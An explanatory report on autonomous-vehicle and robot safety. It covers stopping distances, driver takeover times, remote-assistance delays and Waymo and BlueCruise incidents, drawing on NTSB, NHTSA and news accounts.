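The space in which a crash is inevitable grows quickly with speed. If a car heads straight at a wide wall and can brake at 8 m/s², a crash is inevitable within 1.6 metres of the wall at 5 m/s, 6.3 metres at 10 m/s and 25 metres at 20 m/s. A delay before braking increases these distances.

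Limits on braking have the same effect. In Tempe, about a second before the software recognised an emergency, Uber's car was already too close to stop within its own braking limits.

*Inevitable collision states* applies the idea to robots that can see only part of their surroundings. The robot should choose only movements that leave it able to avoid an unexpected obstacle. For a car, this means being able to stop within the distance it can see is clear. With 30 metres of clear road, a 0.6-second delay before braking and deceleration of 8 m/s², the highest safe speed is about 63 km/h. Adding a one-second pause before braking lowers that speed to about 45 km/h.

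### People hidden behind parked vehicles

A clear road ahead is not enough when a child may run out from the side. Suppose the child becomes visible at the edge of a parked car and has to cross a gap of g metres, at u metres per second, to reach the moving car's path. The car will have stopped by then if its speed is no more than

b × (g/u − τ),

where b is its braking and τ the delay before braking starts. The table uses 8 m/s² and 0.6 seconds.

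| Gap between the parked car and the moving car's path | Highest speed if the child walks at 1.5 m/s | Highest speed if the child runs at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 7 mph | None |
| 3 m | 25 mph | 7 mph |
| 4.5 m | 43 mph | 16 mph |

When a car passes 1.5 metres from parked vehicles, a child running out reaches its path before the brakes take effect, so no speed guarantees safety. Leaving more space helps as much as slowing down, and a car that can move away from the parked vehicles may not need to slow as much. On a narrow street, the car can't move over or slow down enough to rule out a collision.

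RSS avoids this problem by limiting which hazards the car must plan for. It requires the car to take care where visibility is poor, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow the car to assume that a hidden pedestrian will not dart into the road. If one does, the car must brake as soon as it can see the person. It may still hit them, but under RSS it would not be responsible.

That may be a reasonable way to assign blame, but it does little to protect children. But the limits on how fast hidden road users are expected to move can vary by place, so regulators could require cars to allow for a running child near a school.

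### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based partly on video from the school and the car. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was passing a queue of five vehicles in the opposite lane at 17 mph. The girl got out of the last vehicle, went between it and the large SUV stopped ahead of it, and hurried across the road. The car braked but hit her near its right headlight. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

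According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. In Waymo's computer model of the same situation, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Because impact energy grows with the square of speed, the car's impact would have had less than a fifth of the energy of the modeled driver's.

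Waymo's comparison is evidence that the car reacted quickly, but it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been going that fast. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety, told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that a careful, competent driver would have avoided the panic stop by adjusting to the chaos of school drop-off or taking another route.

In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a new model of a careful driver, developed with Delft University of Technology. The older model mainly estimates when a driver would react to a threat. The new one can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids it, which is closer to Koopman's standard. Waymo's announcement gives no result for Santa Monica.

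A rough calculation suggests that a small difference in speed could have mattered. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. If the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph at impact, that amount is 17² − 6² = 253. A car braking equally hard from the same point at u mph would therefore have hit her at √(u² − 253) mph.

| Speed before braking | Estimated speed at impact |
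|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph |
| 15 mph | None; the car stops just short |

The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, but the NTSB notes that a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. FOX 2 Detroit's *Waymo vehicle hits child in Santa Monica* also reports a city ordinance that limits drivers to 15 mph in school zones when children are present. The car was within the posted limit, but it may have been going too fast for the conditions. If the girl had appeared a couple of metres closer, the car could not have stopped in time even at 15 mph.

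Waymo's defenders compare the car with real drivers, who are often less careful than Koopman's hypothetical driver. Riggs, an academic who directs a research initiative on autonomous vehicles, notes in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars obey school speed limits that many people break. Riggs adds that a faster car would have caused a much more severe collision, and the estimate for 25 mph supports this.

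NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car used "appropriate caution", given the time of day and the children nearby. In March, the NTSB reported that it had not yet determined a probable cause and was still investigating all aspects of the crash. Both investigations remained open in June, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026).

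### The freezing robot problem

The main objection to this kind of caution is that there is always another reason to slow down. If a car had to guarantee that it could stop for a child running out from behind any parked vehicle, it could not drive down many ordinary streets. A car that stops in the middle of the road can also create a new hazard, as the car that blocked an ambulance crew in Austin did.

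Robots in crowds have the same difficulty. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, describe the "freezing robot" problem, in which the planner judges every way forward unsafe once the surroundings become complex enough, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, found the rule against entering inevitable collision states too strict for crowds because it made robots stop and wait too often. They propose letting a robot proceed if its estimated probability of collision is acceptably low.

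Trautman and Krause argue that poor prediction of where each person will walk is not the main reason robots freeze in crowds. A robot facing a row of people walking towards it shoulder to shoulder would find no gap, even if it could predict each person's current path perfectly. People get through such crowds because others turn a shoulder or step aside, and a planner that treats people as moving obstacles does not account for this.

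Their remedy is to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, first estimate how likely each path is on its own. They then multiply the probabilities together and reduce the result for any combination of paths that brings two individuals too close. For each pair at each moment, the reducing factor is

1 − α·exp(−distance/(2h²)),

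where α sets how strongly the model penalises closeness and h how far the penalty reaches. With α = 0.99 and h = 0.5, the factor is 0.01 for two individuals in the same place, 0.87 at one metre apart and 0.98 at two metres. The most probable combination is usually one in which everyone gives way a little. The robot takes the first step of its own path in that combination, observes how people respond and calculates again.

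Trautman and colleagues tested the method in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, where a robot had to travel six metres through the crowd. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone, neither was managing to avoid the other, and the operator had to stop the robot.

| Models people making room | Predicts people's likely destinations | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
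| No | Yes | 126 | 63% |
| Yes | No | 89 | 28% |
| Yes | Yes | 108 | 19% |

Modelling cooperation mattered more than predicting destinations. The planner that did not account for people making room was less safe because its excessive caution led it to creep along the walls, where it often ended up in unsafe situations. A simpler planner, which moved straight ahead only when the way was clear, was always safe but stopped moving altogether above 0.55 people per square metre.

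An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people behaved. All the planners failed consistently in the densest crowds. People had to notice the robot before they could make room for it, and they largely overlooked an early version, so the team gave it a human-sized torso, a head and a sun hat.

A more recent planner, *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), has the robot join a group of pedestrians going in a suitable direction. One part of the software chooses a point to follow, and another plans safe movements towards it over a short distance. In tests with recorded pedestrians and with simulated ones that reacted to the robot, it froze less often and moved more safely and efficiently than it did with the other methods tested.

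It is harder to judge how well such methods would work in a real crowd. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations do not report tests at densities above those used in training. The simulated people in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) do not react to the robot. The robot therefore cannot succeed by forcing them to move, but the tests also cannot measure cooperation. The simulation has 20 people in 144 square metres, about a quarter of the density at which the simple planner in the cafeteria stopped.

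Cars can use the same remedy where people can see each other, as when a driver leaves room for a merging car, but it is riskier at speed. The cafeteria robot could stop within half a second, so it could usually recover if someone failed to step aside. A car at 17 mph needs longer to stop. A child hidden behind an SUV also cannot make room for a car she has not seen, so the car has to provide the safety margin by slowing down and keeping farther from the SUV.

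## Can a person respond in the time available?

Slowing down gains time, but if the design leaves the decision to a person, their response may use up all of it. A driver at the wheel usually needs a few seconds, while a remote helper may need much longer, especially when other cars are also waiting for answers.

### How long drivers take to respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly people take over from an automated car. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sat in a driving simulator, often reading or using a phone, while the automation drove. When an alert sounded or a hazard appeared, the researchers timed how long the volunteer took to brake, steer or press a button. Across 520 results from 4,556 participants, the average was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels 85 metres.

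Takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because the experiments set different tasks. Volunteers who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, while those given a 60-second countdown took 19.8. People with a minute to spare have no reason to hurry, so a slow takeover does not prove that the driver needed that long. The average was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency.

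Many of the experiments compared two conditions directly. The table gives the average differences.

| Condition | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time allowed, compared with less | +1.35 s |
| Driver holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Driver reading or watching something hands-free | +0.29 s |
| An alert, compared with none | −0.58 s |
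| Driver's second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| An alert with sound or vibration, compared with a purely visual one | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and alert type each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of practice suggests that drivers respond faster in experiments than they would on the road. A volunteer expects something to happen and may get several attempts, while a car's owner may go months without an urgent takeover.

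A later meta-analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, also found that alerts shorten takeovers. But it found that heavier traffic was associated with faster takeovers, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that traffic slowed them by about half a second. Heavy traffic may keep drivers watchful but also give them more to check before they act.

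Averages are a poor guide to safety because the slowest drivers are most likely to crash. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020), who both worked on the 129-study synthesis, caution that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages suggest. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds in the synthesis measures how much the experiments' averages differed, so it does not show how much individual drivers differed.

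Individual experiments show the spread better. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) lists results from Li and colleagues, whose volunteers were reading when a low-urgency alert came. Younger drivers took 3.61 seconds on average (standard deviation 1.79), and older drivers took 4.33 seconds (standard deviation 1.84). Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. If they follow a log-normal distribution, a standard choice for data of this shape, the averages and standard deviations imply the following.

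| Time since the alert | Younger drivers yet to respond | Older drivers yet to respond |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 18% | 29% |
| 7 s | 5% | 8% |
| 10 s | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The 10-second figures are the least certain because they depend most on the assumed shape of the tail. They also leave out drivers who are asleep or drunk.

### Touching the controls and understanding the road

A driver can grab the wheel before knowing what is wrong, so Liang and colleagues distinguish when a driver is physically ready to drive from when the driver first acts deliberately. Physical readiness takes about the same time in different situations, probably because it is largely a reflex. The time to a deliberate action varies much more because the driver first has to see what is happening, understand it and predict what will happen next.

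Researchers usually count a takeover as deliberate once the driver has turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. The test is practical, but a startled driver who swerves without looking would also pass it. Takeover time is therefore closer to a lower limit on the time a driver needs than to a full measure of it. Martens and Zhang point out that their synthesis did not measure how well people drove after taking over.

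Drivers who get less time to take over respond sooner but drive worse, and some overreact. An experimenter who measured only takeover times might therefore conclude that a short warning works better than a long one.

Many experiments allow seven seconds between the alert and the point where the automation can no longer cope. According to Liang and colleagues, the researchers who popularized this figure found that drivers given seven seconds still understood the situation poorly. Recommendations from the experiments that Liang and colleagues list range from 5 to 15 seconds. In another experiment, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15, although their preference reflected comfort as well as safety.

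Alerting drivers earlier helps only up to a point. If an alert comes long before they can see any reason for it, they may dismiss it as a false alarm.

### The ten-second rule in UN Regulation 157

The evidence suggests that the ten-second minimum in UN Regulation 157 is enough for nearly all alert drivers to start taking over. In one experiment with a ten-second allowance at 100 km/h, drivers took between 1.4 and 6.7 seconds, so even the slowest had more than three seconds left. An earlier survey of 17 studies, which Zhang and colleagues cite, also concluded that ten seconds is adequate, but noted that the driver's state and the situation affect how well people cope.

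The car keeps driving during the ten seconds the rule allows, then slows down and stops if the driver has not taken over. The rule therefore does not depend on every driver responding in time. A driver who needs 12 seconds causes an unwanted stop, but not necessarily a crash.

Most sudden hazards don't allow ten seconds' notice, however. To give that much notice, a car has to recognise an obstacle 167 metres away at 60 km/h and 361 metres away at 130 km/h. Takeover requests therefore suit limits the car can foresee, such as the end of the motorway. For anything closer, the car has to brake by itself.

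Partial automation may give the driver no warning, because the driver is already supposed to be watching. The time available to respond starts when the hazard comes into view, even if the driver isn't looking.

### The 2024 BlueCruise crashes

Two fatal crashes within nine days show what can happen when nobody is watching the road. Each happened at night and involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode. The table draws on the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), except for the times to respond, which are estimates that assume hard braking at 1 g after a 0.2-second build-up.

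| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 24 February 2024 | 3 March 2024 |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in a work zone |
| Vehicles in the Ford's lane | One stationary car | Two stationary cars |
| Deaths | The driver of the stationary car | The drivers of both stationary cars |
| Time the hazard could be in view | About 12 s | About 5 s |
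| Time to respond before braking had to start | About 10 s | About 3 s |
| Braking by the driver or the system | None | None |

The San Antonio driver had plenty of time to respond. The driver of a car ahead had seen the stationary Honda and changed lanes to avoid it. The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station and kept looking at his car's central screen. In the last five seconds, he looked at the road for about a second in total at most, and his final glance at it lasted 0.2 seconds.

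The Philadelphia driver had much less time, mainly because the shape of the road gave her a clear view of only about 160 metres, compared with about 400 metres in San Antonio. Speeding also reduced her time to respond to about 3 seconds, from the nearly 7 she would have had at 45 mph. She may have had even less than 3 seconds, because a car ahead of her may have hidden the stopped vehicles until it swerved around them. The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would have left almost no margin. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to see the hazard and at least begin to avoid it.

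She was also drunk, with a blood alcohol content that the NTSB estimated at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, against a legal limit of 0.08. She was probably using a phone held up in front of her.

#### Why the monitoring did not help

BlueCruise tracks the driver's eyes with a camera and alerts a driver who looks away from the road for five seconds. It alerted the San Antonio driver 29 and 8 seconds before impact, and the Philadelphia driver 26 seconds before. In the last five seconds, however, it classified both drivers as attentive.

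In San Antonio, a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the five-second timer, so a driver could watch the road only about 4% of the time and never get an alert. In Philadelphia, the driver's phone was in line with the road, and the software could not distinguish looking at one from looking at the other.

A driver can look at the road and still miss a hazard. The NTSB cites laboratory research in which people watched brief clips of traffic. When half the clips contained a hazard, people could reach 80% accuracy after less than half a second of viewing. When only 1% did, they missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. So when hazards are rare, most of a machine's alarms are false, and people are also more likely to miss the real hazards. This applies to drivers whose automation has worked for months, because they have learned to expect an empty lane.

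Looking away for longer also slows the response. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens, drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average to respond to a hazard, and crashed more often. Drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds and never crashed.

#### Why the cars did not brake

Both cars were going faster than 65 mph, the speed above which Ford's adaptive cruise control filters out vehicles that its sensors have never registered as moving. In the Philadelphia crash, the sensors registered the stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, about 15 metres away, so the cruise control could have done very little even without the filter. In San Antonio, the module that should have logged the detections recorded nothing, so nobody can tell whether the sensors detected the Honda in time and the filter suppressed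 the response.

Automatic emergency braking had no such speed limit for vehicles, and it was on in both cars. But it would brake only at the highest of six confidence levels, and in Philadelphia the recorded confidence stayed at the lowest. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems with radar and cameras to reach the confidence level needed to brake for a stationary vehicle in such conditions. The owner's manual warned of weaker performance at night but did not mention this difficulty with stationary vehicles.

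In effect, Ford had left the driver to handle stationary vehicles when travelling at high speed, but BlueCruise made it easier for the driver to stop watching. The NTSB cites research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. That research covered older Nissan and BMW models, so it is indirect evidence about BlueCruise.

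In April 2026, the NTSB (2026) recommended that Ford modify BlueCruise in new vehicles so that it works only when automatic emergency braking is on. At the time of the crashes, a driver could switch emergency braking off and keep using BlueCruise. The change would restore that protection for drivers who do this, but it would not have prevented these three deaths, because neither driver had switched emergency braking off.

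The NTSB's advice on speed is more relevant to what happened. It asked Ford to tighten the setting that lets drivers cruise at up to 20 mph over the speed limit, and asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that tie an automated system's top speed to what it can handle. BlueCruise worked at up to 80 mph hands-free and 113 mph with hands on the wheel, but even the future US braking standard requires cars to avoid a stationary vehicle only at speeds up to 62 mph.

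Better emergency braking could save lives even when it cannot prevent a crash. The NTSB calculated that if a car traveling at 74 mph began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would hit a stationary vehicle at about 39 mph. According to research the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end crash is about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph. A distracted driver may need several seconds to respond, while the brakes could make most of that difference in less than two seconds.

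### Asking someone outside the car

A driverless car sends difficult questions to remote human agents. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 of these agents on duty at any time for about 3,000 robotaxis, or about one for every 43 cars.

A remote agent begins with less information than a driver. The car has to send its images and its question, and the request may have to wait for a free agent. The agent then studies an unfamiliar scene and sends an answer back. The total is

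wait = sending + queue + human response + return.

Sending a request to a person and returning their reply usually take a fraction of a second. The request may spend no time in the queue on an ordinary day, but many minutes on a bad one.

### The San Francisco power cut

The December 2025 power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. The cars could usually do this without help, but they sometimes sent requests for confirmation, and these arrived faster than Waymo's human agents could answer them.

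An invented example shows how quickly such a backlog grows. Suppose cars send 60 requests a minute and each takes an agent half a minute. Each minute brings 60 × 0.5 = 30 minutes of work, so the company needs 30 agents. If it has only 20, they answer 40 requests a minute and the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 300/40 = 7.5 minutes. Even if demand then fell to 20 requests a minute, the agents would need another 15 minutes to clear the backlog.

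The wait is very sensitive to the details:

| Change to the example | Backlog after 15 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| 25 agents instead of 20 | 150 | 3 minutes |
| 40 seconds per request instead of 30 | 450 | 15 minutes |
| 30 requests a minute instead of 60 | None | Almost none |

If each request takes ten seconds longer, the wait doubles. That could easily happen in a gridlocked city, where each scene is harder to understand. Halving the number of requests removes the backlog.

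At the same half-minute per request, Waymo's 70 agents could handle 140 requests a minute, or one from each of the fleet's 3,000 cars about every 21 minutes. This works well when cars need help at different times, but in a power cut many need it at once.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the crossings alone would not explain the backlog. Even if all of them happened within six hours and needed confirmation, they would have produced about 19 requests a minute, which ten agents could handle at half a minute per request. The requests must have been more concentrated, taken much longer to answer, or also come from cars with other problems. Waymo describes a "concentrated spike" but does not give the number of requests or agents, or the length of the delays.

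The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, considered several explanations before Waymo published its own. The cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected everything the agents suggested. Smith also suspected that Waymo, like others in the industry, had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when there were too many. In its account, Waymo confirmed the backlog but did not reveal how it ordered the queue.

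The order in which agents answer the cars can matter as much as the number of agents. Images from that day show some robotaxis blocking others. If ten cars are stuck behind one, answering the front car first may free all eleven, while answering the other ten does nothing until it moves. A system that treats every car as a separate case cannot take advantage of this.

Smith mainly criticizes what the cars do while they wait. A fully driverless system is supposed to keep itself safe without human help. If a car pauses in a live traffic lane in a way a human driver would not, Smith says, it arguably belongs in a lower category of automation that still relies on a person. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have also called for emergency plans that account for overwhelmed remote assistants and lost communications.

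Waymo paused its service during the power cut, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in stages. Afterwards it began to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer requests for help, instead of only adding agents to answer the requests. That should work for power cuts, but it would not help with a different event that causes many cars to request help at once, unless Waymo has prepared the cars for that event too.

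### When an answer arrives too late

Even a short delay can make a correct answer dangerous. Suppose a car is waiting to turn left, and an oncoming car is 75 metres away, travelling at 15 m/s. The oncoming car will arrive in 5 seconds and the turn takes 3, so "go" is a safe answer if the waiting car receives it within 2 seconds. If the answer takes 3 seconds, the turning car will still be in the junction when the oncoming car arrives.

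Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LAVQA*, list several questions of this type, including whether to merge in front of another car or enter a junction before a pedestrian reaches the crossing. They propose to judge an answer by the situation when the car will act on it. If the agent answers at time t and the delay is τ, the answer counts as safe only if

P(no collision at time t + τ) > 1 − λ,

where λ is the accepted risk. Their software predicts how other road users will move and shows the agent a map of where the danger will be after different delays. In simulations, this reduced collisions more than eightfold compared with a system that ignored the delay. The human delays were simulated too, so the result does not establish how well real agents would use such a map under pressure.

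The car should answer many of these questions itself instead of asking a person. A gap in traffic lasts a few seconds, and the car's sensors can measure it more precisely than a person looking at a screen. It makes more sense to ask a person whether a road is closed or a traffic signal has lost power, because the answer will probably still be true in half a minute. Designers can also give each answer an expiry time, after which the car has to ignore it and assess the scene again.

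### When the answer is wrong

In Austin, Texas, a car had time to wait for an answer, but the answer it got was wrong. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop in this situation, and an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to do so.

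The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No." The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the stop, and nobody was hurt.

A faster answer would not have helped, because the car had already stopped and the correct answer did not change. The car had made the right decision on its own, and the person consulted reversed it. This is a problem for the argument that a person should confirm a machine's judgment, which assumes the person is more likely to be right.

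How much weight an answer deserves depends on what the car already knows. Suppose its software is 90% sure that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 32%.

The agent is more reliable than the software in this example, but the chance of driving past a bus with children getting on is still almost one in three. If a second agent independently gave the same answer, that chance would fall to about 2%. But two agents looking at the same unclear image could easily make the same mistake, so the real gain would be smaller.

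Passing a school bus whose signals are on may kill a child, while waiting for one whose signals are off delays a few people, so a car should need much stronger evidence to go than to stay. Waymo could, for example, let a single agent tell a car to remain stopped but require further evidence before the car passes a possible school bus.

The NTSB has not yet established why the agent answered "No" or how the software weighed the answer against its own detections. In October 2025, NHTSA had already opened an investigation into earlier cases of Waymo cars passing school buses, and in December Waymo had notified the agency of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles.

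### What companies disclose about remote assistance

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven refused to reveal how often their cars need help. It also found no federal standard for how long an exchange between a car and a remote agent may take.

The companies that answered reported average one-way network delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's was 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines, who make up about half its agents. May Mobility's worst reported delay was 500 milliseconds. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

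Markey's office treats these delays as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That research concerns people who steer a vehicle from a distance. Most of these companies say their agents don't do this, but Tesla's can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. For an agent who only answers questions, network delay is a small part of the wait. Waymo's overseas agents add about 0.2 seconds to a round trip compared with its domestic ones, while the queue in the worked example added 7.5 minutes.

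The companies assured the senator that their cars would reject dangerous advice. The report cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt this, and lists a slow connection and an agent without a US driving licence as possible causes. Neither seems likely. The bus's signals were active before and after the agent answered, so an image half a second old would also have shown them active. The agent was in Michigan, while the agents Waymo does not require to hold a US licence work overseas.

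Waymo's undisclosed request rates matter more than the network delays. Without those rates, nobody outside the company can judge whether 70 agents are enough for 3,000 cars, or how large an emergency would overwhelm the agents. A regulator would also need to know how often agents are wrong and how long they take to answer, including on the worst days. An average would hide a bad afternoon in San Francisco, just as an average takeover time hides the slowest drivers.

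Markey (2026) has asked NHTSA to investigate, but acknowledges that remote assistance is not unsafe in itself and may be an important backup. In a statement published with the report, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced planned legislation on network delays, agents' location and qualifications, and what companies must report.

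## Is stopping safe?

A driverless car usually stands still while it waits for an answer. A slow answer does little harm if the car is in a parking bay, but the stop itself can do harm if the car is blocking the only road to a fire.

### Why a stop is the default

There are good reasons to make a stop the default minimal risk condition. Stopping is possible after nearly any fault, because a car that has lost a sensor or can no longer interpret the scene can usually still brake. Once stopped, it can't run into anyone and no longer has to see, predict and steer correctly many times a second, and a person has time to help.

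The risk of stopping depends on the place, the other traffic and what happens next. Suppose a car stops in a motorway lane that carries 900 vehicles an hour, and one approaching driver in 10,000 fails to notice it in time. The expected number of crashes is 900/10,000, or 0.09 an hour, so the risk of a crash within ten minutes is about 1.5%. On a city street with 300 vehicles an hour and the same failure rate, the risk would be about 0.5%, and crashes would happen at lower speeds.

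Suppose the car on the motorway could instead drive slowly to the hard shoulder with a damaged sensor, at a 0.1% risk of a crash. Staying stopped in the lane becomes more dangerous than moving after 0.001/0.09 hours, or 40 seconds. Stopping can therefore be sensible for half a minute but a mistake for ten minutes, and the car can seldom predict how long a stop will last.

This calculation covers only people who might hit the stopped car, not people waiting for an ambulance that the car is blocking.

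### Cars that froze in the way

On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. It had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and refused to treat emergency scenes as rare "edge cases".

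The letter gives no incident count or rate per mile, so it cannot show whether driverless cars obstruct emergency crews more often than human drivers do. It also groups together two failures that need nearly opposite remedies, since a car that freezes in front of an ambulance needs to move and one that drives past flares should have stopped sooner.

Two incidents in Texas, both involving empty Waymo cars, show how freezing happens.

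| | Austin, 1 March 2026 | Dallas, 28 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Shooting that killed three people and injured 15 | Gas explosion that killed three people and injured five |
| What the car was doing | Making a U-turn | Making a three-point turn |
| Who moved it | A police officer | A deputy constable |
| Time taken | Under three minutes in all, according to Waymo | About three and a half minutes from the deputy's first contact |
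| Effect on the response | An ambulance took another route | Disputed |

Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reconstructs the Austin delay from a bystander's video. The officer arrived about 30 seconds into the recording and scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo. He took another 30 seconds to get in, then nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving system and drive the car into a parking garage. Local emergency officials told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the encounter did not significantly hinder the response.

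The Dallas delay was mostly a wait for permission. According to KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026), the deputy repeatedly told the car to go forward and reached in to grab the steering wheel before the car connected him to an assistant. The assistant asked for "one second", and more than 30 seconds later reported a problem with the system. When the deputy offered to drive the car himself, the assistant first asked for his agency and badge number.

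Waymo disputes that the car blocked the street. It told KERA that other vehicles passed unimpeded while the deputy dealt with the car. The deputy gave a different impression in an interview in FOX 35 Orlando's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*. He said he could hear sirens, and that another engine was coming down the street with hoses by the time Waymo released the car. Both accounts may be accurate, because a gap wide enough for a car can be too narrow for a fire engine. Neither account shows that firefighters arrived late.

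Each car had stopped partway through a turn, which is close to the worst place to stop because a car 4.7 metres long and 2 metres wide takes up more than twice as much of the road's width when sideways. Waymo said the Dallas car was yielding to passing traffic. Yielding is normally right, but here it kept the car across the road, much as excessive caution keeps a robot stuck in a crowd.

Three and a half minutes is a long time in an emergency, enough for a fire engine averaging 30 mph to cover 1.75 miles. If an ambulance were bringing the only defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest, the survival figures given earlier suggest that a three-minute delay would reduce the patient's chance of survival by roughly a third without chest compressions, and by about a tenth with them. The Austin and Dallas incidents are evidence of a serious hazard, but they don't show that the cars caused any deaths.

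### Cars that drove in

In December 2025, a Waymo car in Los Angeles drove past road flares and into a street that firefighters had closed. KABC's *Waymo car drives into active fire scene in Hollywood* (2025) reports that the car appeared to have at least one passenger, and that witnesses saw it stay there for about ten minutes before turning around and leaving.

Stopping more readily once inside the closed street would not have corrected this mistake. As in Tempe, the system recognized the situation too late to have a good option. The car could block hoses and crews if it stopped, or hit them if it kept moving. Stopping would have been easy before the flares, when the car could still have taken another route.

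Waymo has had the same difficulty with closed motorway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November. In another case, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles considered the repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard" and barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

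To avoid both failures, a car has to recognise an emergency scene from a distance and then either stay out or get clear. Making the car generally more cautious or bolder can't fix both. A car that stops at the first sign of anything unusual would stay out of the fire scene in Hollywood but block more streets like the one in Austin.

### Texas's rules

Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless vehicles since 2017, so Austin could train its officers to move a stranded car but could not set conditions for the company. State lawmakers ordered new rules in 2025. The Texas Tribune reported before the rules took effect that, from the end of May 2026, operators would need authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to carry passengers. They would also have to certify in writing that their vehicles could obey traffic law, and supply a plan for how emergency responders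 should handle the vehicles.

EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) also lists stronger fleet oversight among the changes. Lawmakers had ordered the rules before the Austin shooting, but the shooting made the rules look more urgent.

A response plan can save time. In Austin, where responders had trained for a stranded car, the officer cleared the road within about a minute and a half of arriving. In Dallas, where officials were still working out their procedures in March, the deputy took more than twice as long in May. Two cases are too few to prove that training made the difference, especially as Waymo's assistant reported a fault during the Dallas incident. A plan helps only once a car is in the way and a responder has stopped other work to deal with it.

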